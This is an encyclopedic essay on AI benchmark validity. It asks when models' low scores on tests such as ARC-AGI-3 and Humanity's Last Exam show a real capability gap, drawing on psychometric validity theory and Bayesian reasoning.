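# Benchmark Validity: When a Model's Failure on a Test Is Evidence of a Real Capability Gap

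## Benchmarks, abilities and the claim that a low score reveals a gap

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The published score usually summarises performance on all the items as one percentage. People rarely care about the items themselves. Test makers choose puzzles such as recolouring squares on a grid because they hope that success at them goes along with a more general ability, such as abstract reasoning. Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure a construct. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they have to infer it from scores.

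People now very often infer that AI models lack an ability because the models fail a test that was built to measure it and that humans pass. A good example dates from 25 March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the result: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." (Frontier models are the most capable ones of their day.) According to the same post, the benchmark points to a remaining gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations."

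ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by early September the model had scored 99.9% on the benchmark under one set of test conditions and 62.7% under another. The two announcements came less than six months apart. Models may have gained an ability in that time that they almost wholly lacked in March. The March score may also have understated what models could already do, or the September scores may overstate what they can do now. The percentages are compatible with any of these explanations or a mixture of them.

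### Intent, separation and validity

The argument in the launch post runs together three statements that need different evidence.

One question is what the makers designed the test to measure, which can be answered by reading what they wrote. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, states that the designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception, so the games wait for the player's move instead of running in real time.

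Another is about separation, the observed fact that humans score high and models score low on the same test. To establish it, one runs the test. The foundation did so with nearly 500 members of the public and with four leading models, which scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at release. (The human figure of 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.)

The conclusion, though, depends on validity, the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of the scores. Here the interpretation is that a low score reflects a weak ability to explore, learn and adapt. Supporting it requires knowing why test-takers fail, which neither the designers' plans nor the two percentages show. Without that support, a difference in scores is not evidence of a capability gap, a real difference in the ability itself.

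Writers can easily slip from stating what a benchmark is meant to measure to claiming that it does measure it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from the months when the foundation had only a preview to show, describes the benchmark as "designed to measure" generalization and intelligence, which is a statement of intent. The slogan at the top of the page calls it "The first eval that measures human-like intelligence in AI", which is a claim of validity. At the time, the preview consisted of six games, three of them still unreleased.

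A test can be designed with sincere intent and separate two groups reliably, yet its results can still be misinterpreted. Suppose a university wants to compare the reasoning of first-year students with that of retired professors of logic. It commissions twenty good logic puzzles, but the printer shrinks the booklet to tiny type and the professors have all left their reading glasses at home. The students average 90% and the professors 5%. A week later, the university repeats the test with twenty new puzzles under the same conditions and gets the same result. The difference is large and reproducible, but it does not show that the professors cannot reason, because they could not read the puzzles.

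Reading tiny type is a side demand of this test, which means the task requires it even though it isn't part of the construct. The scores can't be used to detect this problem because the professor gets zero for a puzzle whether the difficulty was reading it or reasoning through it. The students' high marks show that the puzzles can be solved, but not why someone else got them wrong.

The booklet may still be a good test for the students, who can all read it. If one student scores 95% and another 60%, the difference may well reflect reasoning. A test is therefore valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores and a particular group of test takers. Similarly, an AI benchmark could rank models sensibly but mislead about the gap between models and people, or the reverse.

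The professors in this example still failed at a real task, reading small type, and an employer who needs a proofreader for medicine labels would be right to care. The possibility that a side demand caused a low score also doesn't show that it did. If the university reprinted the booklet at normal size and the same professors scored 5% again, the type size would no longer explain their scores, and there would be much stronger reason to doubt their logic.

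### Two meanings of "step change"

The phrase "step change" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a large human lead over models at one date, or a jump from one generation of models to the next. ARC Prize used it in the second sense in September, writing that GPT-6 Astra "represents a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities."

A model can score much higher than its predecessor and still fall far short of people. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, against 0.43% for GPT-5.5 about three months earlier. That is an eighteenfold rise, but it still left the model more than 92 points below the human score of 100%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto called the score "scandalously bad and scandalously good", depending on whether one compares the model with people or with other models. It is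 equally possible for models to reach human scores without a sudden jump, for example by gaining five points every year.

The term "step change" is clearer if it refers only to a jump in ability larger than the earlier trend predicts. The difference between people and models at one date is then called a separation when it is in scores and a capability gap when it is in ability. A jump in a single score is not enough to show whether there has been a step change, for the same reason that a low score is not enough to show whether there is a gap.

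### What the solver has to do

Two families of tests supply most of the material for this debate, and they ask for very different things.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles on coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the original set in 2019 alongside a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills rather than performance at any particular task. Each puzzle shows the solver a few example pairs of input and output grids, which measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. A very easy invented example is "find the largest shape and paint it red". Each task has its own rule, so memorising other tasks should not help, and the rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as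 the idea of an object and basic geometry.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules more complex. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people average about 30 seconds per task on the 2019 set and about 300 seconds per task on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzle with a game. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, press an undo button and select a cell. There are no written instructions about what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. The player has to try the controls, watch what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers barred numbers,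 letters, pictures of recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The score depends on how many moves the solver needs compared with people, so a solver that finishes with many wasted moves earns little.

The technical paper divides the construct it calls agentic intelligence into four parts: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out the plan. You can't tell from a low total which part went wrong. For example, Alberto relays ARC Prize's finding that GPT-5.6 almost always figured out a game's core mechanics but lost later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a working plan. That weakness is real, but it is narrower than a failure to "explore, learn, and adapt".

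Humanity's Last Exam is a conventional exam of 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, with an emphasis on very hard mathematics. Academics and other specialists around the world wrote the questions for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Some questions include an image. The solver either picks from several options or gives a short answer that a program can check against the official one. The exam demands a great deal of learned knowledge, which the ARC tests try to strip out.

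"Humans pass it" also means something different on Humanity's Last Exam. The people who took ARC-AGI-3 were members of the public who walked into a testing centre in San Francisco. For Humanity's Last Exam they are specialists, each presumably at home in a small part of the exam, and no single person could be expected to do well on the whole. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) nevertheless took the low accuracy of the models they tested to show a "significant gap" between those models and the expert human frontier "on closed-ended academic questions". Because this claim is limited to the kind of question on the exam, it needs less support than a claim about human-like intelligence does.

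### Where the inference gets used

The makers of these tests want people to draw conclusions from the results. Phan and colleagues released their exam to inform research and policymaking, and the ARC Prize Foundation says its official leaderboard should give the public a sense of how close models are to human-level general intelligence.

The conclusions reach the public, often in a strong form. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, a news report on the preview, quotes the project team: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When the full benchmark came out, The Decoder reported the creators' view that scores below 1% showed how far AI was from human-like adaptability. Alberto went further in July,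 writing that there is no AGI until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, but also wondered in the same essay whether the low scores might prove "a fleeting artifact" once models have better memory.

Forecasters also treat failures as evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where ordinary people averaged 60%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this "clear evidence" that the best models had far less than human-level general intelligence. The post used the score, along with other failures and slow progress on them, to argue against AGI in the very near term. The point about slow progress has not held up for this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. These later scores do not by themselves refute the claim about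 what o3 lacked in 2025.

That post also claims that a high score would not show that a system is AGI, while a low score does show that it is not. A reader's comment under Alberto's essay makes the same point using the philosopher Karl Popper's view that tests can refute a theory but never prove it. However, a failure refutes the claim of general intelligence only if the test takers failed because they lacked general intelligence, which is the point in dispute. If a low score were enough, the tiny booklet would have shown that the professors lacked general intelligence.

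The Forum post's second piece of evidence was that OpenAI's o4-mini could not play hangman. In two games, the model had wrongly rejected letters that were in the word. A reader commented that the original prompt had worked fine for them, but that the model went wrong when they asked for a harder word with a vaguer clue. The author conceded that "knowing how" covers everything from managing a thing once to managing it every time. Anyone who says that a model cannot do something therefore has to specify what level of reliability they mean.

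Wrongly concluding that a model lacks an ability does more damage in safety decisions. AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and they can treat a low score as grounds for concluding that an ability is absent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes one such decision. Under the company's safety policy, a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic triggers further obligations, including an affirmative case about the most immediate risks. Anthropic had set scores on benchmark tasks below which it could straightforwardly rule out this ability, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but it relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could fully do the job. In one automated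 evaluation, an experimental scaffold (the software around the model) more than doubled the performance achieved with the standard one. The standard score, though correct, would on its own have led to a serious underestimate of the most the model could do.

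## Why a designer's purpose does not make a test valid

A correct score can still mislead, as the one from Anthropic's standard scaffold would have. Psychologists have argued for about a century over what justifies an interpretation of a score. Three American professional associations have agreed to define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses (Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). This definition does not mention what the test's designer intended.

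### Constructs and the relations around them

Some tests need hardly any theory. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks may care only whether the scores predict who will do the job well, and can check them against later job performance. Validating a test is harder when there is no such outcome to check against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to validate tests of constructs for which no fully trustworthy measure exists.

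They imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. But if the test's designer says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when they fail.

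Cronbach and Meehl then add more invented findings. The scores correlate .45 with how tense the student's fraternity brothers think he is, .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety score higher on average than patients with depression, who score higher than healthy people. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which counts against the critic's theory about ambition. Together, these findings make the anxiety interpretation much more credible, although no single result would have been enough.

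Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of expected relations a nomological network. It consists of laws, often rough ones, that connect a construct to other constructs and to what people can observe. On their account, saying what anxiety is means saying what causes it, how it affects people and what it is unrelated to. An interpretation of a test is justified to the extent that the results match these expectations.

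A network can become more reliable than the rough judgement it started from. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted mercury thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with touch. The readings also turned out to fit melting points and gas pressure, and physicists developed a theory that explained why. After that, nobody would have corrected a thermometer because it disagreed with touch. AI benchmark makers can likewise start from an intuition about what reasoning looks like, as long as evidence of this kind follows.

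A designer's purpose is a hypothesis about what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl criticized authors who offered elaborate reasons instead of data, writing that "Rationalization is not construct validation." They also called it naive, in one sense, to ask whether a test is valid, because "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Until the evidence is available, they wrote, test users have no justification for basing final decisions on the test.

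Watching people work through a test can provide some of this evidence. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical competence but students' errors show that they often misread the questions, a low score is weaker evidence that they lack that competence.

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory about the construct is wrong, or the study was flawed. Researchers may revise the test or the theory, but they must then collect new data to check the revision. This rule would apply to both sides in arguments about AI. Someone who decides, once models pass a reasoning test, that it never measured reasoning is revising an interpretation to fit a result, and so is someone who blames the format as soon as a favourite model scores badly. Either may be right, but both need evidence other than the score that prompted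 the revision.

### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave researchers a way to calculate part of this. They observed that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that both affect the scores. In a 1937 study, hunger and thirst in laboratory animals correlated .87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel. Each measure correlated about as closely with itself on a second trial (.83 for hunger and .92 for thirst). Campbell and Fiske concluded that the wheel strongly affected the scores, whichever drive it was supposed to measure.

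Their remedy is to measure several traits, each by several methods, and to compare all the correlations. Convergent evidence means that different methods give similar results for the same trait. Discriminant evidence means that results for different traits are not strongly correlated, even when the method is the same. Agreement between two very similar methods shows only that the measurement is reliable, so showing validity requires methods that are as different as possible.

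The classic failure is a test of social intelligence from George Washington University. Its designers meant it to measure something separate from general mental ability. In data published in 1936, the part that asked people to recognise mental states correlated .47 with an ordinary vocabulary test, but only .23 with the test's own part on memory for names and faces and .31 with its part on sense of humour. These correlations give no evidence that the test measured a separate ability.

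ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both present puzzles on small coloured grids. Because the two tests use much the same method, a model's failure on the second mostly confirms that its failure on the first was not due to chance. The evidence for a gap in abstract reasoning would be stronger if the model also failed to infer unfamiliar rules from written descriptions and from computer code. It would be stronger still if the model did well on tasks that used the same grids but needed no abstraction.

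Campbell and Fiske accept that intent matters in one way, because what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A habit of agreeing with every statement distorts the results of most questionnaires, but a psychologist who studies that habit wants to measure it. The designer's purpose therefore determines what would be a fault in the test, but it takes data to show whether the test has that fault.

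### Two ways to miss the construct

The best-known list of faults comes from Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which tried to unite the kinds of validity that psychologists had distinguished. Messick held that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on who is responding and under what conditions as well as on the items. Evidence that a puzzle measures reasoning in schoolchildren therefore does not establish what it measures in a language model.

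Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so scores on these questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggled with.

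The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores reflect something besides the construct. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format such as JSON. Following the format can itself be difficult for models, so a model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may get the same zero as one that couldn't solve it.

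Messick divides construct-irrelevant variance into difficulty and easiness. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history exam is so wordy that weak readers fail it. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when a musician happens to know the piece set for a sight-reading exam. A test can therefore create a false gap between people and models by being unfairly hard for the models or unfairly easy for the people. Someone who has played video games for years brings many useful habits to an unfamiliar one. The design rules of ARC-AGI-3 removed some of that advantage, but probably not all.

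Underrepresentation affects claims about failure differently. When a test covers only part of a construct, a low score may still be good evidence about that part, but reporting it as a finding about the whole construct is a mistake.

It is often unclear whether a skill is a side demand or part of the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had defined. AI researchers can likewise disagree about whether remembering what happened two hundred moves ago is part of learning a game or a separate requirement. They can accept the same scores and still disagree about whether a model has a gap in its ability to learn.

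### Validity as an argument and validity as a cause

The measurement researcher Michael Kane treats validity as a matter of argument. Whoever proposes an interpretation of a test result must set out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test taker's performance to the conclusion. Others can then check whether the argument is complete and coherent, and whether each assumption is plausible.

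For the claim that ARC Prize made when it launched ARC-AGI-3, the chain might run as follows:

1. The models' moves earned a score of 0.26%, and the scoring rule reflects how well they played.
2. The models would do about as badly on other games of the same design.
3. They would also do badly in unfamiliar situations that are not games.
4. The reason is a weakness in exploring, learning and adapting, and not something else that the games require.

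Any of these steps can be wrong even if all the earlier ones are right. Designers who try to remove side demands will probably remove a few, so their intentions have some bearing on the last step, but only evidence can show how many side demands are left.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their *Validity and Truth* defines a test as valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. Evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid, but does not make it valid.

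A test measures an ability only if differences in that ability cause differences in scores, so a correlation between the two is not enough. Among primary school children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But shoe size does not measure reading ability, since learning to read does not make feet grow. Likewise, the booklet in tiny type did not measure the professors' logic, because differences in their logic had no effect on their scores.

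Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study how an attribute affects test scores, not how it relates to other attributes. For an AI benchmark, that means examining how the model gets from an item to its answer. Messick, who otherwise had a much broader notion of validity, also thought that studying these processes directly might provide the most illuminating evidence.

### Why the human lead is weak evidence

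Besides stating their intentions, makers of AI benchmarks often point out that people pass and models fail. Psychologists call this known-groups evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave used it to check a questionnaire about attitudes toward the church, by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who did not go to church. The scores differed. If they had not, that would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire.

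This check was sensible because churchgoers and their neighbours read and fill in questionnaires in much the same way, so a difference in attitude is the obvious explanation for a difference in scores. There was also good reason to believe, before anyone gave the test, that the two groups differed in attitude.

Neither reason applies to people and language models. They differ in nearly every way, including how they take in a picture, what they have practised and what they remember from one hour to the next. Suppose a test uses a device that measures grip strength and counts any detectable squeeze as a pass. Every healthy adult passes and every language model fails, so the separation is as wide as the one on ARC-AGI-3. The results would be the same if the manufacturer had sold the device as a test of common sense. A test of anything that people have and models lack will separate the two, so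 the separation cannot show which of these things the test measures.

Treating people's higher scores as evidence that a benchmark measures some ability can also be circular. It requires already knowing that people have more of that ability than models do, which is what the benchmark was supposed to establish.

Cronbach and Meehl add that a test is suspect if it separates two groups too cleanly. Some people who never attend church think well of it, so a questionnaire about attitudes to church that perfectly separated attenders from non-attenders would probably be measuring attendance. This warning is harder to apply to AI. Someone who believes that models have no ability to adapt will expect them to score close to zero, so such scores won't make that person doubt the test. The warning applies only if there is other evidence that models have some of the ability, such as ARC Prize's finding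 that GPT-5.6 usually grasped a game's core mechanics.

Known-groups evidence is more useful when the groups are more alike. Comparing versions of a model with and without a particular kind of training is better than comparing a model with a person. Giving one model the same problem in two formats is better still, because only the format differs.

### What benchmark papers report

Most benchmark papers do not even establish a separation. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a small language model's help reduced them to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one, and answered a standard set of questions about each. The answers involve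 a good deal of judgement. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only .52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What the paper provides | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
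| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The figure for definitions is less favorable than it looks, because Bean and colleagues judged that 47.8% of the definitions were contested, often because the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible meanings. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The 53.4% is also a lenient count, since it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want, and Cronbach and Meehl would have called some of those claims rationalization.

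The review covers neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Humanity's Last Exam, both of which appeared after 2024. ARC-AGI-3 would have done better than most benchmarks on this list, since its makers defined the construct it measures and tested people as well as models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define what they are measuring;
- measure that and nothing else;
- choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks;
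- admit the limits of any material they reuse;
- guard against items leaking into training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

The advice on side demands and on errors matters most for interpreting failures. Benchmark makers can test a side demand separately, for example by checking whether a model can produce the required format when the question is trivial. They can also allow retries, which helps distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that slipped on the format. One group that ran dangerous-capability tests many times found that the best scores came from answers the models rarely gave. The models could do the tasks, but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

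The review also uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as a worked example. Its makers describe it as useful for studying informal reasoning, and attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but are less comfortable with treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

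### The argument over importing validity theory

Validity theory is spreading in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats construct validity as one of five things that determine how much a benchmark score supports. Researchers agree less about which version of the theory to adopt.

Freiesleben and Zezulka build on Kane in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026). They write the basic idea as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions.

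The most modest inference uses a model's average error on the benchmark to estimate its expected error on new items of the same sort. This inference is justified if the items are independent of the models, drawn independently at random from one fixed population, and numerous enough. Even these conditions are hard to meet. For example, test makers violate the first when they keep only the questions that current models get wrong.

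Even if the conditions hold, they are not evidence about abilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs sort photographs into categories. Better ImageNet scores show that the field is getting better at classifying images only if the progress carries over to other collections of images and these tasks adequately capture what "image classification" means.

Their other case is closer to inferring a capability gap from failure. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers built models to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all of the models did poorly. This led some researchers to ask whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that more ordinary explanations must be ruled out first, such as too little data or missing information about the families. The failure of many different models does not rule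 these out, because they all used the same data. Similarly, when every leading model fails a benchmark, the cause may be a weakness they share or a feature of the test.

They recommend four steps, repeated as necessary: state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For a result like the one from March 2026, the narrowed inference might be that the leading models played these games very badly under the official test conditions.

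In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (March 2026), Freiesleben argues for going back to Cronbach and Meehl. He objects that Kane's approach helps people check an argument about reasoning without telling them what reasoning is. He therefore thinks researchers should write down the nomological network before they build the benchmark. As a starting point, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top.

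Under this proposal, researchers would build a reasoning benchmark from separate tests of tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. They would first check each test against other tests of the same task, then combine the results into a weighted average and see whether it behaves as the theory predicts. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. A model that fails one set of puzzles would then have failed only one of the several tasks that determine its reasoning score.

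The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a language model's other abilities. Some studies have found models that score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, which does not fit the human pattern. He still prefers to start from human theory, because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the researchers intend.

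Realists such as Borsboom make the deeper objection that a pattern of correlations can fit many different attributes, so it can't identify the one a test measures. Freiesleben quotes the slogan that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." He replies that psychologists have only sparse networks of correlations because it is hard to get the same people to sit many tests, whereas it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model. He adds that if a real attribute does cause the scores, correlations of the expected kind should follow, so checking for them is at least a necessary test.

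The second reply is sound, but anyone who makes it concedes a good deal, since passing a necessary test proves nothing by itself. The first is weaker than it looks because extra benchmarks add little if they share the same format and side demands, as Campbell and Fiske's activity wheel example illustrates.

Freiesleben also replies that realists must themselves show that a language model has an internal attribute that deserves to be called reasoning. He thinks that research on the inner workings of models has so far found mainly narrow mechanisms, such as those for addition or for facts about Paris. If no broader attribute exists, then on the realist definition no benchmark can measure a model's reasoning, and a low score can't show that the model has little of it. A realist could accept this and stop talking about models' reasoning, but Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because such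 language helps people describe and predict what models do. If we keep the language for that purpose, the claim that a model lacks reasoning is about its behaviour across many tasks, and a single benchmark can't establish it.

When a benchmark result conflicts with the rest of the network, either the benchmark or the theory may be at fault, and there is no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben advises often suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still a young craft. If a model did well on every other test of reasoning but scored close to zero on a new set of games, researchers who followed this advice would inspect the games first.

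## How much a failure should change what we believe

Researchers who plan to inspect a suspicious benchmark have to decide how much a low score counts in the meantime. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, even if any system without the ability would fail the test. Logicians call the mistake of assuming otherwise affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that anyone with a fever has malaria because malaria causes fever.

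A similar argument is valid: a system with the ability would pass, the model did not pass, so it lacks the ability. But the first premise may be false. It was false of the professors with the tiny booklet, and people can also fail on a question they can read. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, gives an example. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", including many who know the story, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

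### From a fallacy to odds

Able systems sometimes fail and unable ones sometimes pass, so a failure can only make a gap more or less probable. Bayes' theorem shows by how much:

posterior odds of a gap = prior odds of a gap × P(fail | gap) / P(fail | no gap)

The prior odds measure how likely someone thought a gap was before the test, and the posterior odds measure how likely they should think it is afterwards. P(fail | gap) is the probability that the model fails if it lacks the ability, and P(fail | no gap) is the probability that it fails even though it has the ability. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and it measures how much more probable a failure is with a gap than without one.

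Suppose we think a model is as likely as not to have a capability gap, so the odds are 1 to 1, and it then fails a test that 95% of systems without the ability would fail. If only 10% of systems with the ability would fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. The failure raises the odds of a gap to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. But if faults in the test, such as a confusing layout, would make 80% of systems with the ability fail, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, and the same failure raises the probability to only about 54%.

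The weight of a failure depends on how often systems that have the ability also fail. Suppose 95% of systems that lack the ability fail a test, as do 10% of those that have it. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from a system that lacks the ability. Guarding against memorised answers and lucky guesses is worthwhile, but raising the 95% to 100% would lift this ratio only to 10. Halving the 10% to 5% would double it. Making a test harder may even weaken the evidence from a failure, if the extra difficulty mostly adds failures among systems that have the ability.

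The result also depends on what someone believed beforehand:

| Probability of a gap before the test | After a failure, if able systems fail 10% of the time | After a failure, if able systems fail 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 80% | 97% | 83% |

A sceptic who thought the gap was 20% likely to be real should take it seriously after a failure on the better test. Neither the sceptic nor the believer should change their view much after a failure on the worse test, which may be why arguments over a single benchmark result rarely end.

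In practice, people don't know whether their test is sound or faulty. Suppose the two are equally likely, whether or not the gap is real. An able system then fails 45% of the time on average, the likelihood ratio is about 2.1, and a failure raises the probability of a gap from 50% to 68%. It also raises the probability that the test is faulty from 50% to about 63%. Someone who sees a very low score can therefore become more suspicious of both the model and the test without contradiction.

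### What else a failure puts to the test

According to *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem held that a hypothesis in physics implies what we should observe only when combined with other beliefs, such as beliefs about how the measuring instruments work. Philosophers call these other beliefs auxiliary assumptions. If the observation does not match the prediction, either the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone cannot determine which.

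The prediction that an able model will pass a benchmark relies on at least these auxiliary assumptions:

- the question has one right answer, and the official answer is correct;
- the model received the question in a form it could take in;
- the task required nothing else that the model cannot do;
- the prompt, settings and software allowed the model to use its ability;
- the model's safety training did not make it refuse or distort its answer;
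- the scoring program recognised the answer;
- the failure was not a fluke that another attempt would reverse.

Anyone who goes on to say that "AI" lacks the ability also assumes that the tested model represents the best available ones.

Experts can disagree about which assumption is at fault even in a simple case. Several leading models once failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, list this failure among tasks that may be beyond any language model. *Deflating Deflationism*, published two months later, compares the failure to a limit of perception. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and "strawberry" may reach them as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they have no direct access to the letters. If that is right, the failure is weak evidence about whether they can count.

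The choice of test method can matter too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes how Hu and Frank compared two ways to test a model's grammar. In one, the researcher asks the model whether a sentence is grammatical. In the other, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did better on the second test, so some that seemed not to know the grammar had trouble only with stating a judgement about it.

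Readers often can't check these assumptions from the published studies. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Yet the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a generation and a tier apart. Among the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they don't know how many of the reported failures would disappear.

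Small losses compound. If nine choices in a test each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, together they preserve only 63%. Likewise, nine independent auxiliary assumptions that are each 95% likely to hold have only a 63% chance of all holding.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that an argument can have good evidence for each of its assumptions and still fail because the assumptions do not connect. In a legal-research case, a benchmark result and a study of a system in use could both be sound without one supporting the other.

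### When it is fair to blame the test

Duhem thought no rule could tell scientists whether to give up the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption when a prediction fails. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this choice twice. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where such a planet would be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Le Verrier later tried to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the planet he proposed. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the drift without a new planet.

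When the orbits of Uranus and Mercury didn't match Newtonian predictions, astronomers proposed unseen planets instead of rejecting Newton's theory. This was reasonable both times because they could check by looking for the planet. Someone who blames a benchmark's format for a model's failure should likewise be able to predict what will happen when the format changes. If a model fails grid puzzles only because it misreads the grids, its score should rise when it gets accurate descriptions of them.

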